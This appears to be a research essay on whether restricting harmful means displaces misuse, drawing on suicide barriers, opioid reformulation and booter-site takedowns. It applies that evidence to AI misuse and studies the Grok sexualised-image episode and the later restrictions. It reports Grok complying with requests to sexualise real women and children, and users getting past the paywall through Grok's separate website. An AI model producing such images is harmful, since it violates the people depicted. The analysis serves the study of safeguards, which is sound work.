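In the Australian state of Victoria, one bridge accounted for about 40% of suicides by jumping until a barrier went up between 2009 and 2011. Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, compared roughly nine years before the barrier with nearly nine years after it. Nobody died at the bridge afterwards, and suicides by this method across the state were 65% below the expected number.

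At places other than bridges, suicides by the method rose from 93 in the earlier period to 143 in the later one. Dwyer and colleagues nevertheless estimate that suicides at those places were 26% below the expected number (with an interval from 61% below to 30% above), because their model attributes the increase to population growth and a long-term trend. They may be right, but the model fits one straight trend to all twenty years, so if displacement had built up gradually after the barrier went up, the model would have counted some of it as trend. The 65% is therefore less certain than its interval (46% to 78%) suggests.

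### The detection problem

Dwyer and colleagues found no change in Victoria's total suicides (ratio 1.01, interval 0.93 to 1.11). Someone who believes in substitution could argue that the people the barrier stopped must have died by other means.

The figures neither support nor refute that argument. Before the barrier, this method accounted for 4.6% of suicides in the state. If suicides by this method fell by 65% and nobody switched to another, the total would fall by 0.046 × 0.65, or about 3%. If everyone deterred by the barrier died by another method, the total would not change. The interval runs from a 7% fall to an 11% rise, so it includes both possibilities.

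If a means accounts for 5% of suicides, removing it completely lowers the total by 5% when nobody switches to another means. If suicides vary from year to year only by chance, researchers need about 6,700 before the restriction and nearly as many after it to have a 90% chance of detecting that fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Victoria has about 600 suicides a year, so this would take more than eleven years on each side, and detecting a 3% fall would take more than thirty. Real suicide rates also drift with the economy and with changes in recording, and a longer study allows more drift.

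Pirkis and colleagues argue that the effect on total suicides may not be the right question for an uncommon method. They are right that an unchanged total is not evidence against a barrier, but it is not evidence for one either, and estimating how many lives the barrier saved still requires knowing whether people changed methods. Too and colleagues pooled the available studies and found a ratio of 0.97 for all suicides, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.14. Because that interval allows for either a decrease or an increase, combining studies has not solved the problem.

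Substitution is easier to measure when the restricted means accounted for a large share of suicides. Poisoning accounted for 79% of suicides in Sri Lanka in the mid-1990s, and gas for 43% in England and Wales in the early 1960s. A large fall in suicides by those methods was bound to lower the total noticeably unless suicides by other methods rose to offset it. This is a good reason to trust these cases more than the bridge cases on whether people switch methods, though people who would have used a common household product may not behave like people who would have gone to a particular bridge.

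Researchers can also study a smaller population in which the means is more common. If a method accounts for 5% of all suicides but 30% of those among young men in one region, removing it could lower that group's total by 30%. Random variation is greater in the smaller group because it has fewer deaths, but the larger expected change usually makes up for this. The number of deaths needed to detect a change falls roughly with the square of its size, so a change six times as large needs about one thirty-sixth as many. A third option is to track the few most likely substitutes separately, because a rise of 50 deaths is easier to detect against a baseline of 200 than one of 6,000.

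The same arithmetic applies to fraud. If criminals use cloned voices in 5% of phone frauds, closing every cloning program would lower the national total of phone frauds by at most 5%, and that total may well change by more in an ordinary year. Researchers would learn more by tracking the type of fraud in which cloned voices are most common, such as calls from a supposed grandchild in trouble.

### When the means is information

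A barrier or a ban removes something physical, whereas an AI model mostly supplies information. The closest parallel in suicide research is a best-selling American book from 1991 that recommended particular methods to people with terminal illnesses. Because the book added information instead of removing a means, its publication can be used to study substitution in reverse, by testing whether more people died or whether people who would have died anyway chose a different method.

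*Increase in Suicide by Asphyxiation in New York City* (Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues, 1993) compared the city's suicides before a book recommending suicide methods came out with those in the year after. Deaths by one of the recommended methods rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

A national study, *Increase in fatal suicidal poisonings and suffocations* (1994), found the same pattern between 1990 and 1991. Suicides by one recommended method rose from 334 to 437 and suicides by the other from 3,143 to 3,314, while the total number of suicides did not change. The first increase is far too large to be chance, but the second is only about twice the standard deviation expected from chance alone.

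The book probably changed how people died, although the data do not show who had read it and, according to the national study, cannot prove it had any influence. The detection problem makes it hard to tell whether the book also changed how many people died. The two increases add up to 274 deaths, and about 31,000 Americans a year died by suicide at the time. If all 274 would otherwise have lived, the total would have risen by less than 1%. Chance alone makes the difference between two such years vary with a standard deviation of about 250. The total would have looked much the same whether the book caused several hundred additional deaths or none.

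In Hong Kong, the overall suicide rate rose as a new method became common. Thomas and colleagues describe how a previously rare method spread there after heavy reporting of a single death in 1998. By 2003 the method accounted for a quarter of suicides, and the overall rate had risen from 12 to 18.6 per 100,000. A quarter of 18.6 is about 4.7, which is less than the total increase of 6.6, so suicides by other methods must have risen too. Something else was therefore also raising the rate, which makes the new method's contribution hard to isolate.

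Daily data give a sharper test of whether the information itself mattered. *The Impact of Media Reporting*, a study of newspapers in Taiwan, found that each report of a death by a newly emerging method was associated with a 16% increase in deaths by that method the next day. Reports of other methods had no such association, possibly because readers already knew about those methods. After early 2002 the newspapers covered the new method less, but deaths by it stayed high, so withdrawing the original source may achieve little once enough people know about a method.

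The internet resembles AI more than a book or a newspaper does, but its effects are harder to date. Germany's suicide rate fell from 1991 to 2006 and then began to rise, with large increases in one method among women and another among men. Paul, Mergl and Hegerl (2017), in *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet*, compared deaths by newly emerging methods with how often people searched for those methods on Google. Even a strong correlation would not show whether the searches led to the deaths, because people may search for a method after hearing of deaths by it or after already deciding to use it.

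New York's figures are what we would expect if many people followed the book's advice but few or none of them would have lived without it. For AI, the clearest lesson is about how to interpret case reports. If an offender asked a chatbot how to commit a crime, the chatbot probably influenced the method, but the crime might have happened anyway.

The apparent lack of effect on total suicides is a weaker guide to AI misuse. Almost everyone already has some means of suicide, so information about another one mostly changes which they choose. But someone who wants to break into a company's network and cannot program may have no workable method without help, so information could increase the number of successful attacks even if it had no effect on the number of suicides.

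Unlike a book, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and help someone past the point where a reader would have got stuck, which could make its effect larger. It can also refuse, or urge someone in distress to seek help, which could make its effect smaller or even protective. A study that compares the year before a book's publication with the year after would be hard to repeat for chatbots in general, because they spread over several years and change with each release. Such a study is more feasible when a company withdraws one function on a known date, provided that researchers can also see where its users go.

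## Telling opportunistic users from determined ones

When a restriction removes the easiest means of doing harm or makes it harder to use, *opportunistic users* give up, while *determined users* switch to another means or get around the restriction. In the formula for harm averted, opportunistic users are the share *q*, and determined users are the share *s* + *b*.

The same person can be either, depending on the restriction. Suppose a con artist expects to make $500 from a month of calls with a cloned voice, and the company behind the program shuts it down. If a rival program costs $20, the con artist will probably buy it. If the only alternative is to spend three weeks learning to run an open-weight model, the con artist may well stop. In general, a person gives up if

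*v* < *k*,

where *v* is what the misuse is worth to that person and *k* is the cost of the cheapest remaining way to do it, counting money, effort and risk. Both can change. The cost *k* usually falls as rivals release new programs, and *v* can fall as a grudge fades or a crisis passes. Calling someone opportunistic therefore makes sense only for a particular restriction, set of substitutes and period.

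People who switch are not always strongly committed, because switching can be very easy. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, which was then offline for about six weeks. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) compared active Parler users with similar users of other fringe networks, using browsing data that people were paid to share. On phones, the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points, while the chance of visiting another fringe network rose by 15.9 points. On desktop computers, the fall was 7.4 points and the rise was 10.9. Total activity on fringe networks did not fall significantly. But opening another free app takes almost no effort, so these results are better evidence about Parler's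 substitutes than about its users' commitment.

### Commitment and skill

Commitment is how much trouble someone will go to, and skill is what that person can do without help. People often assume that the two go together, but all four combinations exist:

| | Little skill | Much skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakly committed** | A pupil who pays a website to knock an online exam offline | A programmer who asks a chatbot for malicious software out of curiosity |
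| **Strongly committed** | A stalker who cannot program but keeps looking for a way into an ex-partner's phone | A professional extortion gang |

A small obstacle may stop both the pupil and the programmer, even though the programmer could write the software unaided. An uplift trial would not detect this effect on the programmer, who does about as well without the chatbot. The trial would show a large uplift for the stalker, but the stalker will keep trying after a refusal, so the effect of a restriction depends on how good the remaining tools are. The gang is willing and able to replace what it loses, so a restriction mostly delays it.

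### People stopped at a bridge

In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published the best-known study of what people do after they are stopped. He traced 515 people an average of 26 years after they were stopped from killing themselves at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Ninety-four per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Although "opportunistic" is a poor word for people in crisis, most of them did not go on to die by another means, contrary to the substitution hypothesis.

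The other 6% is about 31 people. At the ordinary American suicide rate of roughly 12 per 100,000 a year, one or two people in the whole group would be expected to die by suicide over 26 years. Even if some of the 31 died in accidents, the group seems to have remained at much higher risk of suicide than the general population.

The study also had no comparison group, and it shows less about physical barriers than people often claim. Someone stopped each person at the bridge, and some then received hospital treatment, which a barrier does not provide. Those who hesitated long enough to be reached may also have been less determined than those who died. The change in deaths across all sites after a barrier went up, covered in the previous section, is a fairer test.

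Many writers explain Seiden's result by saying that suicide attempts are impulsive, but later researchers have doubted this. In a 2014 review, the psychologist Michael Anestis and colleagues found only a weak link between an impulsive personality and suicidal behaviour, and argued that people rarely act without any forethought. Their view is compatible with Seiden's result, because someone can plan for weeks and still not make a new plan when the first one fails. Sarchiapone and colleagues describe a preference for one method, which a detailed plan may even strengthen. The effect of a restriction depends on whether people replace the lost means, and a planner may be no more likely to do so than someone acting on impulse.

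### Ordinary offenders

Most offenders have more lasting motives than a passing crisis, yet many of them also stop when a crime is prevented. When the criminologists Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Burglars may not do what they tell an interviewer, but studies of crime figures also suggest that many offenders give up.

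Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, carried out the review that Clarke cites, which covers 102 evaluations of preventive measures. The evaluators had looked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of cases. In 27% they found the opposite, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*: crime also fell among places or targets that the measure did not protect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by what offenders might have changed:

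| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

These percentages show how often evaluators found displacement, not how much crime moved. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare displacement to other places with the reduction in crime, the displacement was smaller on average. Evaluators looked for displacement to other places more than five times as often as they looked for changes of method. Yet a change of method may be the most common response in AI misuse, because a user can reword a request that a chatbot refuses.

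The weighted displacement quotient of Bowers and Johnson does measure how much crime moves, by dividing the change in the surrounding area by the change in the protected one, each relative to a comparison area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* gives real counts from a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, where police and others improved lighting and fencing, enforced housing rules and worked with young people. Crimes there fell from 207 to 110. In the surrounding area they fell from 178 to 157, and in the comparison area they rose from 308 to 318. The quotient is

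(157/318 − 178/308) / (110/318 − 207/308) = 0.26.

(The guide prints 0.411, which does not match its own formula.) The positive sign means the surrounding area also benefited, about a quarter as much as the protected area. The project prevented an estimated 131 crimes across both areas.

But the quotient is based on the number of crimes, not the number of offenders. If 20 burglaries move into the surrounding area while the project prevents 20 others there, the quotient is zero, the same as if no burglaries had moved. A value near zero therefore cannot show that all the offenders were opportunistic.

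Researchers can sometimes learn more by finding out who the offenders are. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street market for marijuana, some people claimed it had moved to another corner. According to the Center's guide, the other market was smaller and sold heroin, and observers saw none of the former marijuana dealers there.

### Dependent users and their suppliers

The reformulation of OxyContin shows what happens when many users depend on the product that is taken away. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) point out in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that it is also an unusually clean test of users' own choices, because no other producer could supply the old version of the pill. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths rose most in the states where misuse had been most common, even though these states had no more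 heroin deaths than the others before 2010. For each percentage point that the reformulation cut from the misuse rate, about 3.1 more people per 100,000 died from heroin. Alpert and colleagues agree with Evans and colleagues that there was no net effect on overdose deaths.

They also cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment for drug problems. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin. Only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. Most of the rest presumably kept taking OxyContin in some form, since people could still swallow too many of the new pills. People in treatment are more likely to be dependent than the average misuser, so the survey probably missed many occasional users who stopped.

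Seventy per cent of a third is about 23%. If that is even roughly right, fewer than one user in four moved to heroin, and their deaths were enough to cancel the benefit of everyone else's reduced misuse. A restriction can therefore fail even when most users are opportunistic, if the determined minority turn to something much more dangerous.

Researchers disagree about whether the new pill caused the move to heroin. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence as mixed and cites research that dates the switch to before 2010. Heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but Alpert and colleagues reply that this does not explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010, or why it changed most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest.

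Methamphetamine producers adapted after the US government cut off a large part of their ingredient supply in mid-1995. The economists Dobkin and Nicosia, in *The War on Drugs* (2009), found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. Many users evidently cut down when the drug became expensive and weak. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions were close to their old levels within eighteen. Alpert and colleagues report that other controls on ingredients also raised prices only briefly, because producers switched to ingredients the rules didn't cover.

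A restriction can be worthwhile even if its effect is temporary. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the restriction prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions, because the average reduction over that period was one quarter.

### Hijackers and organised groups

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined whether terrorists had switched to other attacks, using a statistical model that tracks several kinds of attack together and can show whether one rises when another falls. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of officials elsewhere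 rose.

An organised group with a political aim can choose among many kinds of attack and has the resources to plan a new one, so it is more likely to substitute than a lone burglar is. However, not all hijackers of the early 1970s were terrorists. Some wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and the February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to prosecute or return hijackers would also have deterred them. The totals therefore do not show that the people who gave up hijacking were the ones who took other hostages. Lone hijackers may have quit while organised groups switched, which would be hard to distinguish from partial switching by everyone using attack counts alone.

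### Buyers and sellers of cyberattacks

The closest parallel to an AI service is the market for paid denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and using them takes almost no skill. Customers have used them to disrupt school exams and to disconnect opponents from online games.

Police in several countries seized 48 of the largest services in December 2022, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that 23 of them never came back. The other 25 returned under new web addresses, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned.

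If each service had still had a 25-in-48 chance of returning, the probability that all 11 would return would have been less than one in a thousand. The first seizure had apparently removed the less committed operators, two of whom advertised their websites and source code for sale or looked for freelance work. Operators had also learned to return faster, as the median time from registering a new address to getting a site running fell from eight hours to two. Commitment and practice both make people more likely to return, and these data cannot fully separate their effects.

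One site had also returned quickly after an earlier seizure of 15 such sites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that within three days it had a new address among the world's million most popular.

The customers were much less persistent than the sellers. Visits to the revived sites were 80–90% lower than earlier traffic to the seized ones, even though most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones. The second seizure cut traffic to the revived sites by a further 70%, but this time traffic recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign of a smaller and more committed group of users. Few visitors had tried to hide who they were. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes typical customers as young and inexperienced.

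Yet the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40% after the first seizure, and was back to normal in about six weeks. Some of that fall may have been seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. A 30% fall for six weeks prevents about two weeks' worth of attacks. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that such sites reported, survived both seizures, and small new ones appeared. Attack counts do not show how many people are behind the attacks, so some customers may have moved to these services, or a few heavy users may have made up for many who left.

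An earlier campaign gives better evidence of opportunism. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries rose. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped. The advertisements did not block access to the services, so anyone they put off needed very little discouragement to give up.

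### What predicts switching

The Center's guide predicts that addicted, professional and money-driven offenders will keep going, and that people who act on emotion or on an easy chance will stop. Dependence is the best supported of these predictors. Profit is a weaker predictor than it looks. New identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that offenders had switched to other crimes. When police and road closures disrupted street prostitution in part of London, many of the women left the trade, which they had taken up because it was an easy way to make money. Money seems to keep people going mainly when they depend on it or have invested in a business that earns it.

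Organisation matters because a group can prepare. Some operators of attack services kept a stock of spare web addresses, so losing one caused little disruption. A group can also assign one member to find a substitute while the others carry on.

When close substitutes exist, even people who care little are likely to switch, as with Parler. Criminologists add that offenders tend to choose places, targets and techniques they already know, so an unfamiliar alternative may not attract them. AI could weaken this protection, because people who can learn a new technique in an afternoon have less reason to stick to an old one. A chatbot that refuses to write a fraudulent message may still answer a harmless question about how to install other software. Crime studies from before 2020 may therefore understate how readily people will switch.

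Over time, suppliers can rebuild and users can learn, but some people may also lose interest. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* says that most evaluations follow crime for less than two years after a measure begins. That is long enough to detect a website that returns in a day, but perhaps too short to detect a group that has to learn a new skill.

### A procedure for AI misuse

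An AI company can use its own records to help tell some opportunistic users from determined ones. One useful sign is how many people stop when misuse becomes slightly harder. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model. After each new obstacle, 800 of them each have a 20% chance of continuing, and the other 200 each have a 90% chance. The company adds three obstacles in turn, such as a refusal, a day's wait and an identity check.

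| Obstacles so far | Weakly committed, still trying | Strongly committed, still trying | Share of the previous row who carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | |
| One | 160 | 180 | 34% |
| Two | 32 | 162 | 57% |
| Three | 6 | 146 | 78% |

Each obstacle removes mostly weakly committed people, so the share who carry on rises from one obstacle to the next even though nobody has become more determined. If everyone were equally committed and the obstacles were equally hard, the share would stay constant. Learning would also make the share rise, so the company should check whether the same individuals get past obstacles faster each time.

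Random assignment would make the test stronger. The company could not ethically give dangerous help to half of its suspected misusers, but it could refuse them all and randomly vary what comes with the refusal. Some would see only a refusal, some would also see a legal warning, and some would have to wait before using the model again. If far fewer people try again after a warning than after a plain refusal, many of the suspected misusers were weakly committed. The results would show how *q* changes with *k*, at least for people who had no easy substitute.

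A second sign is whether a small share of accounts makes most of the repeat attempts. Of 10,000 accounts that a model refuses, suppose 7,000 try once, 2,500 try three times and 500 try forty times. The last 500 are 5% of the accounts but make 58% of the 34,500 attempts. A company would conclude that most of its problem is determined users if it counted attempts, but opportunistic users if it counted accounts. It needs to count people to estimate *q*, and to count attempts to estimate the chance that one of them eventually gets through.

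Repeated requests don't always show commitment. At one seized attack service, Vu and colleagues saw requests surge to around 500 a day for about six weeks, mostly from a single customer. They think the customer was probably a reseller whose software kept sending requests after the service was gone. A company should separate automated traffic from people who change their wording or open a new account after a refusal. Even rewording is ambiguous, because someone with a legitimate purpose may rephrase a request that the model refused by mistake.

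Finally, researchers have to find out who continues on another service. Someone who stops using one chatbot may have quit or may be using another, and the first company's records look the same in both cases. The best design follows the same people across services, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did. This requires a large panel, since only 344 of the more than 112,000 people they tracked were in the group of active Parler users they analysed. Serious misusers of AI would be far rarer, and they would be unlikely to join a panel that records what they do.

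Where a panel is impossible, companies could compare counts. The guide on assessing displacement advises choosing in advance the places where offenders are most likely to go, and keeping them about as large as the protected area, so that any extra crimes stand out. A company that blocks one kind of image would do better to track two or three rival apps that make similar images than the whole internet. The guide also warns against choosing places where something else is changing. If a rival tightened its safeguards in the same week, the change would hide any users who moved there.

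### Users who look new and users who look gone

Banned users often return under a new name. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts in January, each belonging to a different person, and 300 of those people open new accounts. Every month from February to December, the company bans the 300 new accounts and the same people open replacements. By the end of the year it has banned 1,000 + 11 × 300 = 4,300 accounts, none of which returned. If it counts each account as a person, it will conclude that there were 4,300 misusers who all quit after one ban, when in fact there were 1,000 people and 30% of them never quit. It will have overestimated *N* and *q*, and both errors make its bans look more effective than they are.

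Companies can link accounts through payment cards, phone numbers or devices, but this can also mistake several people for one, because relatives share computers and a whole school may share one internet address. Vu and colleagues' figures can be wrong in both directions because they count internet addresses rather than people. Of about 653,000 addresses used to visit the seized sites, 75% were used to try only one site and 25% to try several. Someone who tried two sites from two addresses would look like two people who each gave up, and two pupils who tried different sites from the same school could look like one persistent visitor.

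Two imperfect methods of linking accounts can be combined to estimate how many returning users both missed. Suppose payment records identify 120 returning users and device records identify 100, with 60 on both lists. Payment records therefore identify 60% of the people on the device list. If they identify the same share of all returning users, the total is 120/0.6 = 200. The two lists contain 160 different people, so both methods missed 40. Epidemiologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many people use illegal drugs. It assumes that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. But people who are careful to change their card usually change their device too, so the true total is probably higher than 200.

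Users who move out of sight cause the opposite error, because they appear to have stopped. The Center's guide warns that offenders may move to areas without data or to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. The most obvious way for AI users to do this is to run an open-weight model on their own computers, which leaves no records with any company. Anyone who saw only the traffic to the revived attack sites would have concluded that most customers had quit, although attacks had already returned to their earlier level.

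When some people vanish, it is more honest to give a range than to assume that they quit. Suppose 1,000 people lose access to a tool that works 10% of the time, and that the best substitute works 6% of the time. Researchers find that 150 have got around the restriction and 200 are using the substitute, but they cannot trace the other 650. If all 650 quit, the restriction averts

1,000 × (0.85 × 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.06) = 73

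successful cases. If all of them switched without anyone noticing, the figure is

1,000 × (0.85 × 0.10 − 0.85 × 0.06) = 34.

Tracing even a random sample of the missing would narrow the range a great deal. If researchers traced 100 of the 650 and found that 70 had quit, the best estimate would be about 61, plus or minus roughly four. The sample has to be random because the people who are easiest to trace have probably also taken the least trouble to hide.

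## What happened when AI tools were restricted

Several times since 2023, companies and governments have cut off an AI tool, or a website that spread its output, on a known date. Researchers can study what users did next, as they have after pesticide bans and the installation of bridge barriers. The two best-documented cases involve sexual images of real people made without their consent.

### Grok on X

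Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and the social network X belongs to the same group. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways to use Grok. People can address its public account on X, chat with it privately within X, or use a separate app and website. Anyone can see images that the public account makes in a public thread, but images made in the other two ways stay private unless the user shares them.

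Grok's public account had been able to edit photographs since about April 2025. On 23–24 December, X added a button that took users from an image on the network to Grok's website, where they could edit it. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the public account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Many users were asking it to undress women and children in real photographs.

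Grok could already make these images before Musk's post, so the fourteenfold rise came mainly from publicity. In the formula for harm averted, *N* rose while *pₐ* stayed about the same. Other software for making such images had existed for years, and most of the new users had presumably not bothered with it. They seem to have been opportunistic users, but many might also have lost interest even if nothing had stopped them.

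Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues, writing for the *New York Times*, used AI models to examine 525,000 images from 1–7 January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and included men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies about three million overall. A third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, is somewhat lower. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she found about 6,700 an hour over one day in early January, or roughly 160,000 a day, compared with an average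 of 200,000 a day in the *Times* estimate.

On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate app still generated images without a subscription. On 14 January, X announced that the public account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

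*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. In its sample, 53% of images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, compared with less than 10% on 13–14 January. Verified users, who pay for their accounts, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

These figures allow a rough guess at the change in numbers. Suppose that subscribers went on requesting as many images as before and that nobody else subscribed. The number of images would then have fallen by 78%, and the number showing people in minimal attire by about

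1 − 0.22 × (0.10/0.53) = 96%.

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no percentage. Daily counts for the following weeks would remove the need to guess the size of the reduction, but none seem to be public.

Even if the 96% is about right, the restrictions may not have caused all of it. X imposed the paywall at the height of a craze, when Grok was producing nearly 500,000 images a day, and use might have fallen anyway. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, which also removed some users. Authorities in France, Britain and California opened investigations within the same two weeks, and the publicity may have deterred others. An interrupted time series cannot separate these causes, because nine days of rapid growth are too few to project what would have happened without the restrictions.

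The timing also makes it hard to separate the effects of the two restrictions. The share of images with people in minimal attire had already dropped by 13–14 January, before or just as X announced the block. AI Forensics infers that X had put some safeguards in place. But subscribers may always have asked for different pictures from everyone else, in which case the share fell because the others left. AI Forensics could probably check this, since it knows what proportion of the earlier images came from verified users. If about half of those users' images had also shown people in minimal attire, a change in who was asking could not explain the drop.

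### What happened out of public view

Grok's own website was the most obvious substitute for its public account. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found that after the paywall anyone could make such images on the website without logging in. AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people on 20 January. Much as New York drug dealers had moved from the kerb into the foyer, someone who only wanted the picture could switch to the website in a few seconds for free.

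Nobody outside the company can say how many people did so. When the Canadian commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked for a count of harmful images from the separate app and website, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one. X reported only that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. Dufresne also said that Grok's makers had reported a 50% reduction, according to *Grok’s sexualized deepfakes violate Canada’s privacy law, watchdog rules* (2026). He did not say which dates or products that figure covered. If it covered everything, and public images fell by more than 90%, most of the remaining images were private.

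Moving to a private tool may still reduce the harm. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts addressing Grok were replies to other people's posts, so the victim and the victim's followers could often see the result. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, note that abusers previously had to find a tool, supply a photograph, generate the image privately and then post it somewhere. The public account combined these steps into one request. People who mainly wanted to humiliate someone publicly lost more from the restriction than people who wanted an image for themselves. In the earlier formula, *pₛ* may be close to *pₐ* while *hₛ*, the harm per success with the substitute, is lower than *hₐ*.

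The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) has since announced that X and xAI will provide quarterly reports and independent audits on whether their safeguards work. To measure displacement, the reports would need daily counts for each of the three products, starting before 23 December and using the same definition throughout. A falling count for the public account alone would not show whether misuse had moved to the other products.

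### Why 65% and 3% cannot be subtracted

Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, well after both restrictions. In about 50,000 of them, Grok had generated an image that the researchers could still retrieve. They confirmed that in 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

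It is tempting to set this beside the 65% from early January and conclude that the restrictions removed 95% of the problem. But the published shares measure different things:

| Dates | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| 29 December–8 January | Images of people in sexual positions, revealing clothing or suggestive fluids | 65% |
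| 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | below 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Conversations in which Grok met a request to sexualise a real person | about 3% |

The definition behind the 65% includes anyone in swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had consented. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request, a real person and a compliant result. Strictness made a large difference in their data. An AI model first flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3%, and a human reviewer then rejected 42% of those. A looser definition would also have included some images that the block allowed. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely stopped putting women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

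The denominators also differ, since one figure is a share of images and the other a share of conversations. Neither gives the number of images or victims. If we assume for simplicity that each conversation produced one image, the number of images behind a 3% share depends on the public account's total output. If the account had returned to its rate before Musk's post, about 35,000 images a day, 3% would be about 1,000 a day. If it had settled at about 108,000 images a day, 22% of its rate during the surge, 3% would be more than 3,000 a day.

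Fontana and colleagues also could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, possibly because X or the users had deleted them. Abusive images are more likely than others to be deleted, so the 3% share may be too low. If all 1,436 conversations had been abusive, the share would be 5.8%.

Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before January, so they do not claim that the restrictions worked or failed. They do show that the block did not stop every case. More than a month after X announced it, their sample contained about 41 confirmed cases a day, and they saw only some of the public conversations and none of the private ones. A fairer comparison is possible because AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests and 20,000 images in December. Applying the same model, instructions and human review to both collections would at least make the two shares comparable.

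### Who kept asking

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of those who asked Grok for an image. The 170 users (20.3%) who made more than one request accounted for 56.2% of the total, and the nine most active made a fifth of all requests, about 34 each.

This kind of concentration is one sign of determined users, and these users had also already got past the paywall. But there is no equivalent breakdown from before the paywall, so nobody can tell whether it drove away less committed users or whether a few users had always made most of the requests. The Centre for Information Resilience examined one hour on 7 January and found some prolific accounts, but it did not publish their share of the requests.

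The sample also makes users look less persistent than they are, because it includes only some of their requests. If every user made five requests and the researchers had an independent one-in-ten chance of seeing each, 80% of the users in the sample would appear exactly once, nearly the proportion that Fontana and colleagues observed. The nine heaviest users show that requests must have been spread less evenly than this, but some of the 669 people who seem to have asked once had probably asked many times.

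Fontana and colleagues suggest that restrictions aimed at repeat requesters could reduce the problem without eliminating it. As a rough estimate from their figures, banning each of the 170 repeat requesters after their first case in the sample would have prevented 857 − 170 = 687 cases, or 45% of the total, if none had returned. A paywall makes such bans easier to enforce, because a banned user needs a new means of payment as well as a new name. The Centre for Information Resilience makes this point in the paywall's favour, but also reports widespread anger that X had turned abuse into a paid feature.

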